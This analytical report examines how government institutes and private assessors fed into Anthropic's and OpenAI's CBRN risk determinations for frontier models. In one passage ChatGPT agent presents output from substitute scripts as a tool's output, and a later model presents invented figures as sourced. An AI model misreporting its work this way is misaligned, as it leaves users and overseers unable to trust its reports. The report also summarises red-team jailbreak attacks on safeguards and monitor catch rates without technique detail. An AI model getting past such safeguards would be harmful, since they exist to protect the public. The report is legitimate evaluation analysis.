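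Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company on this point on launch day. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including "warning sign evaluations", by the time it reached ASL-3. The company replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the detailed evaluations were still missing. Anthropic was therefore ruling out ASL-4 with a published general description of the level but no agreed tests for it. A government institute with its own tests for state-level threats could have added a good deal.

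### The passage on American and British testing

Anthropic's system card runs to more than 120 pages and describes the government testing in two short paragraphs near the end. The US AI Safety Institute, soon to become CAISI, and UK AISI jointly tested Opus 4 before its deployment. They independently assessed potential catastrophic risks in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic says that the institutes will receive a minimally redacted copy of its capability report, and that their work complements its own testing.

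The passage reports no scores or findings from the institutes and does not mention whether they agreed with the determination. It also leaves out which version of the model they had, for how long, and which biological questions they asked. It names only Opus 4. Anthropic had already chosen the protections for that model, so a bad result would have forced a change only for Sonnet 4, which the institutes may not have tested.

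One release earlier, in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic stated that the same institutes' testing added to its understanding of the model's capabilities relevant to national security, and that "we drew on this analysis to inform our ASL determination". It had also given both institutes, and the private evaluator METR, a copy of the capability report for feedback. In the Opus 4 passage, Anthropic does not claim that the institutes' testing informed the determination. It writes that they "will also receive" the report, which suggests that they had not yet seen the final version when Anthropic published its decision.

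This difference may be an accident of drafting. Elsewhere in the Opus 4 card, Anthropic says that it shares its complete assessment with its red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners, a description that fits the institutes. But Anthropic had just credited government testing with a part in an earlier determination, which makes it less likely that leaving out such credit for Opus 4 was an accident.

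Anthropic ran no tests of its own for the chemical and nuclear parts of the threshold and relied on government bodies instead. The institutes' work on Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges, relates to the decision about safeguards, not the assessment of the model's capabilities.

### The partners who called Opus 4 "qualitatively" different

Anthropic's published reasoning for activating ASL-3 relies partly on one outside observation. The company cited Opus 4's clearly superior performance on some CBRN tasks and added that some external red-teaming partners found the model "qualitatively" different from any they had tested before. The system card makes the same remark but says "several" partners instead of "some". If these partners included a government institute, its judgment helped Anthropic justify the decision publicly.

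Neither document identifies these partners. Deloitte is the obvious candidate, because it is the only organisation Anthropic names as a red-teamer of the model for the ASL-3 biological question. The expert who tested for ASL-4 does not fit, because that expert found Opus 4 about as capable as its predecessor. Since there were "several" partners, they must include at least one that Anthropic does not name in this role.

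Anthropic's wording suggests, though not conclusively, that the remark does not refer to the institutes. In the section on CBRN tests, Anthropic mentions "both our external red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners", as though these were two groups, and it describes the institutes' work as pre-deployment testing. But the contents list of a later Anthropic system card has an entry for ASL-4 red-teaming with CAISI, so the company has also used "red-teaming" for government work. The remark is evidence of outside influence on the decision, but not of government influence specifically.

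### Confirming or decorative

The timing suggests that the institutes' joint testing did not lead to the protections, which Anthropic had planned before the release of Opus 4 was settled. The timing does not show whether the testing influenced the formal determination. The testing took place at some point before 22 May, so the executives may have had the results when they made the determination, or the results may have arrived too late to be considered.

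The institutes' tests covered CBRN weapons, among other subjects, but may not have measured uplift to novices, which is what the threshold concerns. An institute could test a model thoroughly on chemistry and biology without measuring how much it helps novices. Anthropic calls the assessments independent, but there is no public description of their methods.

It is quite plausible that the institutes reported a similar jump in biological ability and that this made Anthropic's executives more confident in their decision. Anthropic lists "third-party assessments" among the evidence it gathered for the determination, and the section with that title in the same document covers only the two institutes. Under its policy, staff were also supposed to incorporate available outside findings. Anthropic keeps some CBRN results secret because they are sensitive, so it would be expected not to publish the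 institutes' findings even if the executives had read them closely. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had "benefited immensely" from insights from its work with CAISI and UK AISI, although it named no model or finding.

One reason to think the government institutes' testing had little influence on the decision is that Anthropic's published argument works equally well without it. To explain its concern, Anthropic cites the virus-acquisition tasks, the expert red-teaming and the model's better use of tools. In both the activation report and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it credits Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with informing its understanding of the threat. According to Obsolete, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME by saying that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological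 weapons better than earlier models in internal testing. Anthropic also reached a firmer conclusion about Sonnet 4 without citing any government test of that model, so it evidently did not think it needed one to make a determination.

The published evidence supports the second case more strongly. Without the institutes, the record would still show the same protections for Opus 4 and the same stated reasons for them. A decisive private report from an institute could have affected the formal wording, but such a report would be hard to reconcile with a determination that remained so undecided. Nothing suggests that either institute challenged Anthropic.

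Government testing may have had more influence one model earlier. Anthropic used the institutes' analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when determining that model's safety level, and it warned in the same document that the next model might well need ASL-3. It then decided to prepare the ASL-3 protections in advance. The institutes could have contributed to that warning, and so to the protections on Opus 4. However, Anthropic attributed the warning to its "recent CBRN testing" without mentioning the institutes, and neither of its two reasons for preparing early refers to a government finding.

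### The provisional status since May 2025

Anthropic called the ASL-3 decision provisional and said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Anthropic released an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025. The biological section of its system card covers tests for ruling out ASL-4 and some additional automated ASL-3 tests. A month later, Anthropic still described the protections on the Opus 4 family as precautionary and said these were the only models for which it could not rule out meaningful help to an attacker.

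In a review published with version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic said the ASL-3 standard had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. That benefit did not depend on whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic says it also released later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3, so it had little practical reason to settle that question afterward.

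## The published record of OpenAI's High biological designations

Two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar precautionary choice. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and does long research tasks. OpenAI treated the launch as High in the biological and chemical category, which it had not done for any earlier product, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

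OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the new one was slightly better. Each recent gain might look minor, but OpenAI believed that a series of them could carry a model over the threshold. Only three months earlier, its Safety Advisory Group had determined that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High, according to the system card for those models.

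To overturn a designation based on this argument, an outside tester would have had to show that o3 was far from the threshold. A finding that ChatGPT agent was only slightly better than o3 would have been consistent with OpenAI's premise.

### OpenAI's tests against human experts

OpenAI compared the agent's scores with those of human experts, and the results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. Every model compared, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, so by July 2025 this test could not distinguish a model near the High threshold from one well below it.

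On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than any earlier model but worse than the median score of 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for o3, but lowered it after further work to remove contamination, where a model finds an answer online instead of working it out.

A third test covered tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work or knowing others who do it. All the models scored above 63%, the cutoff for the top fifth of PhD experts, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%.

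OpenAI does not explain which of these human scores, if any, corresponds to the High threshold. The results are compatible with a model on the cusp, but also with one below High, which is how the Safety Advisory Group had classified o3 in April.

### What the private assessors found

The clearest sign of a change came from SecureBio, where eight staff members used a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it better than o3 on tasks that depended on searching and comparing many sources, and roughly equal on other tasks. They thought this advantage gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

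SecureBio's best-known figure comes from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that very few scientists can answer. SecureBio picked ten that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered 4 correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get 4 or more right about one time in twenty. The result is decent evidence that the agent searched the literature better than o3, but it does not measure a general gain in biological skill, because SecureBio chose the questions to reveal a difference in search.

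The other results were less clear. The agent failed the same hard questions from SecureBio's virology test that o3 had failed. It scored below o3 on two other sets of questions, but OpenAI's product had apparently changed during the testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chain of searches. In one task, the agent designed DNA fragments almost perfectly. In another, it could not run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

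Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the model by hand. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, and that this made obscure publications easier to find. They could also combine several requests, such as background, experimental design and practical advice, in a single exchange.

OpenAI asked experts at Signature Science, which specialises in national security work in the life sciences, to test whether a version of the model without safeguards could help design new biological threats. The model summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources with designing a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous. The experts rated none of the exchanges as Critical. This supports OpenAI's decision not to go above High, but has little bearing on how much the model could help novices.

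Seven more experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, then completed a survey in which they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist on questions that needed no tools but was weaker when acting on its own. The experts saw the greatest potential benefit for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, and even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars to the model's errors. Because the High threshold concerns novices, this evidence counts somewhat against a firm finding that the model had reached it, though the experts were worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

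OpenAI also tested novices directly, although it reports the results as evidence about safeguards. Participants without a biology background took two quizzes of an hour each about producing abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax, one with search engines and the other with ChatGPT agent. On abrin they averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax the averages were 37.8% and 36.9%. The agent had its protections switched on, so these scores are weak evidence of what the underlying model can do. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one, but a smaller effect is still possible.

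### Where UK AISI and CAISI appear

In the capability section, OpenAI credits SecureBio, Signature Science and the seven experts, along with the firms that helped write its test questions, but does not name UK AISI or CAISI. Both institutes appear later, under safeguard testing, which is part of the safeguards decision. OpenAI gave them early access to prototypes and a set of biological queries, and they tried to get the model and its monitors to let harmful answers through. UK AISI found several attacks, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

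By September, CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models in chemistry and biology for more than a year, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). That period includes the April finding on o3 and the July decision on ChatGPT agent. But the post contains no biological results, and the CAISI work on ChatGPT agent that it describes concerned the product's computer security. It describes UK AISI's biological work as a search for ways past the safeguards.

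The results are missing, but OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent would seriously help novices. If that was honest, CAISI had not given OpenAI such evidence, or OpenAI had not accepted it. CAISI also cannot have persuaded OpenAI that its models were safely below High, so any findings it had reported on this model by July left OpenAI uncertain.

OpenAI's published argument does not depend on any government finding, so outsiders cannot credit CAISI with a part in the determination. This does not show that CAISI had no findings or that OpenAI ignored them. The decision depended on a belief that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and CAISI was testing OpenAI's models while the company formed that belief, so CAISI's results could easily have contributed.

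### GPT-5, a model no better than o3

Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. The evidence was weaker than for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company still had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, and that the model remained on the cusp of it. OpenAI applied the designation primarily to prepare for later updates, which might be more capable.

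SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3. The model averaged 41.4% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts. It scored slightly higher than o3 on World-Class Biology (47.6% against 44.1%) and lower on questions about human pathogens (53.7% against 58.3%). The helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830 in a long plasmid-design task. On OpenAI's new test, built from 52 unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3.

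The Safety Advisory Group placed o3 below High in April, but in August it recommended High for a model with nearly the same measured biological ability. The group seems to have changed its decision more because it had become less tolerant of uncertainty than because the models had changed. Caution had also become easier, because OpenAI could reuse the monitoring models it had built for ChatGPT agent.

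OpenAI says that CAISI and UK AISI both evaluated GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, its cyber capabilities and its safeguards. CAISI had early access under a newly signed agreement that covered testing before and after deployment. OpenAI mentions the evaluations in one sentence in its account of safeguard testing and gives no capability results from either institute, but its capability section includes a table of SecureBio's scores.

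On the public record, the institutes' capability work on GPT-5 had no real effect on OpenAI's decision to designate the model High for biology. OpenAI said the reason was to prepare for future models, and no finding about GPT-5 itself could have weakened that reason much.

Evidence that GPT-5 had reached Critical could have mattered more, but it would probably have come late. METR, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5 for risks from autonomous behaviour, noted that it got access after the best time to add protections against those risks, which can arise while a company is still using a model internally. An institute that tests a nearly finished model for Critical has the same problem, because the safeguards for that level are due during development.

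### The designation becomes routine in 2026

OpenAI has kept applying the designation. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, describes a safety approach similar to that for earlier models in the series, and the company later confirmed that it had treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI first extended the designation to its Instant models in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 5 May.

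GPT-5.5, released that spring, is the only model for which OpenAI reports a government finding about biological capability. OpenAI gave CAISI two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one representative of the launch version and one that refused less often. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the checkpoints could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

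This finding is of little use in judging the High designation. CAISI tested how much the model helps experts, but the designation concerns help to novices. CAISI also compared GPT-5.5 with a model that OpenAI had called High only as a precaution, so finding "no broad increase" does not resolve the doubt about whether that model met the High threshold.

The finding bears more directly on Critical than on High, because Critical includes helping experts with new threats. It is also relevant to a danger between the two levels, that of helping experts work with known threats. By the time it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had identified this danger as an additional concern and designed its safeguards to cover it.

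CAISI's result is therefore the closest to confirming input, since it supports keeping GPT-5.5 below Critical in biology. OpenAI does not make that connection. It explains why GPT-5.5 falls short of Critical in cyber, but in the biological section it lists CAISI's result alongside the others without explaining how much weight it gave each one. The word "broad" also does not rule out an increase in some narrower skill.

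OpenAI's own tests of expert-level skill were also reassuring. The company had decided in advance that a 30-point gain over GPT-5.4 in biochemistry would call for further investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points. GPT-5.5 almost never identified the one working protein among five similar candidates, and OpenAI had set the level for concern at 50%. But GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version, scored 81.67% on the tacit-knowledge test, above the experts' consensus score, which no model had beaten in 2025.

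SecureBio's findings were less reassuring than CAISI's. It tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints between 2 and 9 April, and the later one scored at or near the top among models on biological knowledge and above every human expert. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern for biosecurity, partly because it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

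SecureBio's and CAISI's findings may be compatible. SecureBio's strongest results came from knowledge questions, and the model did not outperform those already on the market on practical tasks. Frequent refusals also limited SecureBio's analysis of one set of practical tasks. CAISI had a version that refused less often, so it may have been better able to measure the model's capability.

OpenAI went beyond precautionary language for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialist model it trained from GPT-5.5 for work in the life sciences. It wrote that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" but fell below Critical. This result doesn't settle whether the general models meet the High threshold, because OpenAI expected Rosalind to exceed the ordinary GPT-5.5 in beneficial biological work and found that it did.

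OpenAI then treated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card's contents list has an entry for UK AISI's safeguard tests but does not break down the biological capability tests, so it doesn't show whether CAISI contributed to them.

Before this release, OpenAI showed US government officials the models' capabilities and, at their request, began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI does not say whether biology or any test result prompted the request, and there is no sign that the request changed the models' biological designation.

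| Launch | OpenAI's position on High in biology | Government capability evidence | Government safeguard evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary, after small gains | None credited | CAISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Precautionary, mainly for readiness | CAISI and UK AISI credited, no results | CAISI and UK AISI, with results from UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Continued from GPT-5.4 | CAISI, with a brief result | None credited in the biological section |
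| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Applied to all three models | None named in the contents list | UK AISI |

SecureBio published its own account of the flagship model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, Sol scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. Its 68% on World-Class Biology was about nine points above GPT-5.5. A helpful-only version reliably found a known way past one commercial system for screening DNA orders, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. SecureBio's scientists judged that Sol gave experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful uses but still needed human judgment.

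After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. SecureBio's summary therefore provides more information about Sol's biological ability than OpenAI's reporting of the institutes' biological capability tests provides about any OpenAI model.

### No recorded dispute over the level

OpenAI's accounts of ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 record no case in which UK AISI or CAISI argued that the biological level was wrong, though the company's own accounts might leave out a disagreement in a private meeting. An institute would also have had little reason to object. It would have had to argue for weaker protections despite acknowledged doubt if it thought a model was below High, and if it thought the model was clearly High, only OpenAI's wording would have needed to change.

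An objection would have been more useful in April 2025, when OpenAI placed o3 below High. If an institute believed that o3 already gave novices serious help, objecting then could have brought the stronger safeguards forward by three months. An objection that a later model had reached Critical would have mattered even more, but CAISI's published finding on GPT-5.5 suggests that GPT-5.5 had not reached it.

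### How outsiders read the first designation

OpenAI had said that it could not establish whether ChatGPT Agent met the High threshold, which describes a model that could provide meaningful assistance to novices. Some of the first coverage made the designation sound like a finding. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, said the High classification meant the model could provide that assistance.

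The same article quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who was more careful. He called the risk "very real" but acknowledged that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. Barak attributed his view to OpenAI's evaluations and to external experts. The published record matches his account, since the external experts it names as assessing capability are all from the private sector.

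The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence and for its detailed system card and extensive outside red-teaming. The praise for caution is fair, because OpenAI's tests could have supported another below-High finding, as o3's had, and the company chose the more demanding option. The praise for transparency is fair for SecureBio's and Signature Science's work on capability, but not for CAISI's work, because OpenAI published none of it at the time.

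Teran also wrote that OpenAI had focused on detecting prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question. That description understates the blocking. OpenAI did plan to ban persistent offenders, but it also ran automated monitors on all of the agent's traffic and said its main aim was to prevent dangerous content from reaching users at all. Teran raised open questions about how well the protections would resist jailbreaks, who would get trusted access and how quickly OpenAI would catch attackers, but none about whether High was the right level.

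Those questions were sensible because the designation had changed the basis of OpenAI's safety claim. In April, the company could argue that o3 was safe to release partly because its capabilities fell below the threshold. In July, it gave up that argument for ChatGPT agent and relied on safeguards to keep a possibly dangerous model from helping an attacker.

Each safeguard had gaps, though none had to be perfect on its own. The agent's training alone produced safe answers to about 88% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. The monitor that reviews biological conversations caught about 84% of the content it was meant to catch in another deliberately hard set. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release. It judged the remaining risk acceptable because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, users who sought dangerous material might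 lose their accounts, and the company expected to fix weaknesses quickly.

Once OpenAI had made that argument, an institute could help it most by reporting whether the safeguards worked. Because UK AISI and CAISI were placed under safeguard testing, they had no visible part in the capability determination, but a bad result from their tests could still have delayed the launch.

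## Chemical and nuclear risks, where Anthropic relies on government assessments

Both companies had their own test results for biology, which a government finding could only supplement. Anthropic had no comparable results for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, although its CBRN-3 threshold covers all of these. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it relies on partners for those assessments. For chemical weapons, it drew on risk analysis by UK AISI and the US institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons, its formal partner since February 2024 has been the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

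Anthropic had different reasons for relying on government assessments of chemical and nuclear risks. It ran no chemical tests because it gave priority to biology, where it expected the largest consequences, such as a pandemic. It could have hired chemists to test its models, and did so in 2026. Testing models for nuclear risks is much harder for a private company.

### Why nuclear testing is hard for a company

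A company could write questions about nuclear weapons from open textbooks, but it could not mark the most important answers, because governments classify much of what separates a workable weapon from an unworkable one. In biology, experts outside government can often judge whether a model's advice would work. Anthropic says in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that it works with NNSA because nuclear weapons information is sensitive.

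The agency has specialists with the necessary knowledge and a secure place for them to work. From April 2024, its staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

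Secrecy also restricts what NNSA can tell Anthropic afterwards. An official who told it which of Claude's answers about a weapon were correct could be confirming a secret.

Developers can still do some testing themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, lists at least one developer whose evaluations have covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological capabilities. Anthropic could presumably have tested Claude on unclassified nuclear engineering, which would at least have shown whether new models were improving.

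The government's advantage is smaller in chemistry. Officials may know more about particular agents and attackers, but companies can hire consultants who have worked on chemical defence.

### What Anthropic gets back from NNSA

NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic doesn't publish the results or describe the form that the metrics take.

In a hypothetical example, NNSA reports that a new model gave worrying answers in 6% of attempts, up from 2% for the previous model, and advises closer monitoring. Anthropic's executives would know that the risk had risen, but not whether any of the answers could help a real weapons effort or whether the worst one came from the previous model.

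Anthropic could ask NNSA useful questions without asking for secrets, such as whether both models got the same prompts, whether the testers had a helpful-only version, how long they spent testing, and how confident they are in their results. There is no public record of whether Anthropic asks such questions or NNSA answers them.

Anthropic's internal reviewers also have little to criticise in a summary figure from NNSA. In biology, by contrast, they can examine the scoring rubric, read the model's answers and argue about what a result means.

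Anthropic's executives mostly have to trust the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is reasonable because the agency knows much more about nuclear weapons. But Anthropic knows more about getting the best performance out of Claude. If NNSA's testers used poor prompts and missed an ability, Anthropic might not notice because it cannot see enough of the test.

### The nuclear classifier

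The partnership's one visible result so far is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

After a year of testing Claude, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It could not share users' conversations with the agency, so it generated test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, Anthropic revised the classifier, and they repeated the process. Anthropic made more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

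The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, because its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the total. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even if the classifier got all 80 right, its true false-alarm rate could be up to nearly 4%. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and mostly harmless.

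Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East prompted users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations as a group, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

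NNSA therefore changed Claude's protections, but this was part of the decision about safeguards and does not show what the agency thought about any model's capability. Its staff may have drawn up the warning signs because Claude had given them alarming help, or because they had learned from a year of testing what a suspicious conversation looks like.

### What the government assessments could have changed in May 2025

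Anthropic set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model could cross it through its chemical weapons capabilities alone. Apart from the government assessments, Anthropic's stated case contained no test evidence on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 did not depend on government assessments in the same way, because its doubts about the model's biological risks were enough to require ASL-3, whatever the institutes and NNSA had found.

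An alarming result might have changed what the protections covered, though. At launch, Opus 4's classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats. Its ASL-3 standard requires protection against persistent misuse of the capability that caused the concern, so if an institute had reported that Opus 4 might seriously help novices make a chemical weapon, Anthropic would have struggled to justify leaving chemical weapons out. The classifiers' limited scope therefore suggests that the chemical and nuclear assessments were not alarming, or that Anthropic did not find them convincing. The evidence is weak because Anthropic had some other chemical mitigations and does not explain how it set the classifiers' scope.

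The assessments could have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic declared below the threshold and released under ASL-2. The model had to be below the threshold for every kind of weapon, so an institute's finding that it gave serious help with chemical weapons could have overturned that decision. Anthropic's published reasons concern only biology. If the institutes had found that Opus 4 gave little help with chemistry, the less capable Sonnet 4 would probably have given little help too, but Anthropic does not make this argument or publish such a finding.

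Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the institutes or NNSA confirmed or challenged Anthropic's judgment. A published score alone would not settle this, because Anthropic has published no line for chemical or nuclear capability equivalent to the 2.8 line that readers can use to judge the biological planning trial. The company also doesn't state that NNSA tested Opus 4 before release.

Anthropic relies on the government's evidence, but this does not prove that the evidence influenced its decisions. Its executives may have studied the evidence closely, or they may have assumed that biology was the most pressing danger and would have made the same decisions if NNSA had sent them nothing.

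### How the arrangement changed in later system cards

Within months, Anthropic stopped naming the two institutes as sources of chemical analysis. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, states that Anthropic relied on partners for chemical assessments but does not identify them. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic again reported that it relied on partners and had no internal chemical tests.

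The institutes may have stopped supplying chemical analysis, or Anthropic may have shortened the paragraph. Both institutes kept testing Anthropic's models for other purposes. UK AISI took part in the alignment testing of Sonnet 4.5, and CAISI tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on biology.

Anthropic was nevertheless confident that Sonnet 4.5 did not need ASL-4 in any domain. It cited a set of computational biology tasks as its weapons evidence. For chemical and nuclear weapons, it must have either relied on partners' findings that it did not describe or assumed that a model too weak in biology would also be too weak in those domains. Anthropic released the model without naming a government source for chemistry, which suggests that it did not require one for release.

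The paragraph on NNSA stayed almost word for word the same from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. It shows that the partnership continued, but not that the agency tested each new model.

| System card | Government source named for chemistry | Anthropic's own chemical tests | Nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | UK AISI and the US institute | None | NNSA |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | None | None | NNSA |
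| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | None | None | NNSA |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | None | NNSA |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None in the chemical section | Two expert testers | Outside the two weapons thresholds |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None in the chemical results | Expert testers and a trial with ten chemists | Outside the two weapons thresholds |

The last column changes because Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds. The new ones, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, cover only chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026, the areas Anthropic listed as tested under its policy for Claude Opus 4.8 included chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. NNSA may still be testing Claude, but Anthropic would no longer use the findings to help decide whether a model has reached either threshold.

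### Anthropic's own chemical tests

Anthropic appears to have first reported its own chemical test in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. It had two experts in chemical weapons defence question the model. They considered attacks that would kill more people than the worst known terrorist attack, which Anthropic put at more than 3,000 casualties. Like the biologists, they found the model good at drawing together published work and weaker at tasks that needed a new approach.

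Experts in both fields rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached CB-2. No expert gave a 4, and two chemists could not have met that condition by themselves even if both had.

By then Anthropic had added classifiers to block the most serious chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use, alongside the biological classifiers of May 2025. Anthropic does not attribute this change to a government finding.

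The results for Claude Mythos 5 in June were more worrying. The chemical experts rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports that these ratings were higher than the median rating in biology. The model was strongest at comparing candidate agents, following established procedures and planning.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The model gave moderate help overall, and Anthropic called the gain over the control group significant. With only three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak participant could have shifted the comparison substantially. The plans looked plausible, but the model could not solve the problems of scaling them up. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced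 ones.

These tests make it harder to defend the earlier decision to leave chemistry to others. Anthropic had put biology first because a pandemic could do more damage, which is still a good reason. But when it published detailed chemical results, its experts rated the model's help more highly in chemistry than in biology. The government's 2025 analysis might show whether this ability developed gradually, but its results are unpublished, so outsiders have no earlier measurement for comparison.

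Publication has also let outsiders criticise Anthropic's evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* dates the newest automated CB-2 test known to its reviewers to May 2026 and urges the company to develop new ones with third parties. Nobody can review NNSA's nuclear results in this way. Some of them have to stay secret, but stating which models the agency tested and whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would reveal much less than the test itself.

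### OpenAI's use of biology to judge chemistry

OpenAI, by contrast, uses its biological tests to assess chemical risk too, so it needs no separate chemical finding, from a government or anyone else, to make a capability determination.

This works well when a model's biological results are worrying, because a High designation then applies to the whole category. But if a model is more dangerous in chemistry than in biology, a low biological score could keep it below High even though it could help a novice make a chemical weapon.

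The Mythos 5 ratings are a reason not to assume that warning signs will always appear in biology before chemistry. However, they are for another company's model, and the chemists' and biologists' ratings are only loosely comparable because the two groups judged different kinds of attack.

OpenAI has treated its main models as High since July 2025, so the assumption now matters most for deciding whether a model has reached Critical. CAISI could help test the assumption, but OpenAI's published accounts of CAISI's chemistry work contain no separate chemical results.

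## Cyber capability, where developers and institutes both publish results

Outsiders can compare a government test with a developer's decision more easily in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry. UK AISI publishes scores for named models, and OpenAI publishes its own scores along with the capability level it assigned. The results are also easier to interpret, because a model either breaks into a test system or fails to. But test systems are usually much easier to attack than the ones in OpenAI's definition of its top threshold, so higher scores on both government and company tests don't necessarily confirm the level OpenAI assigned.

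### The joint evaluation of 2024

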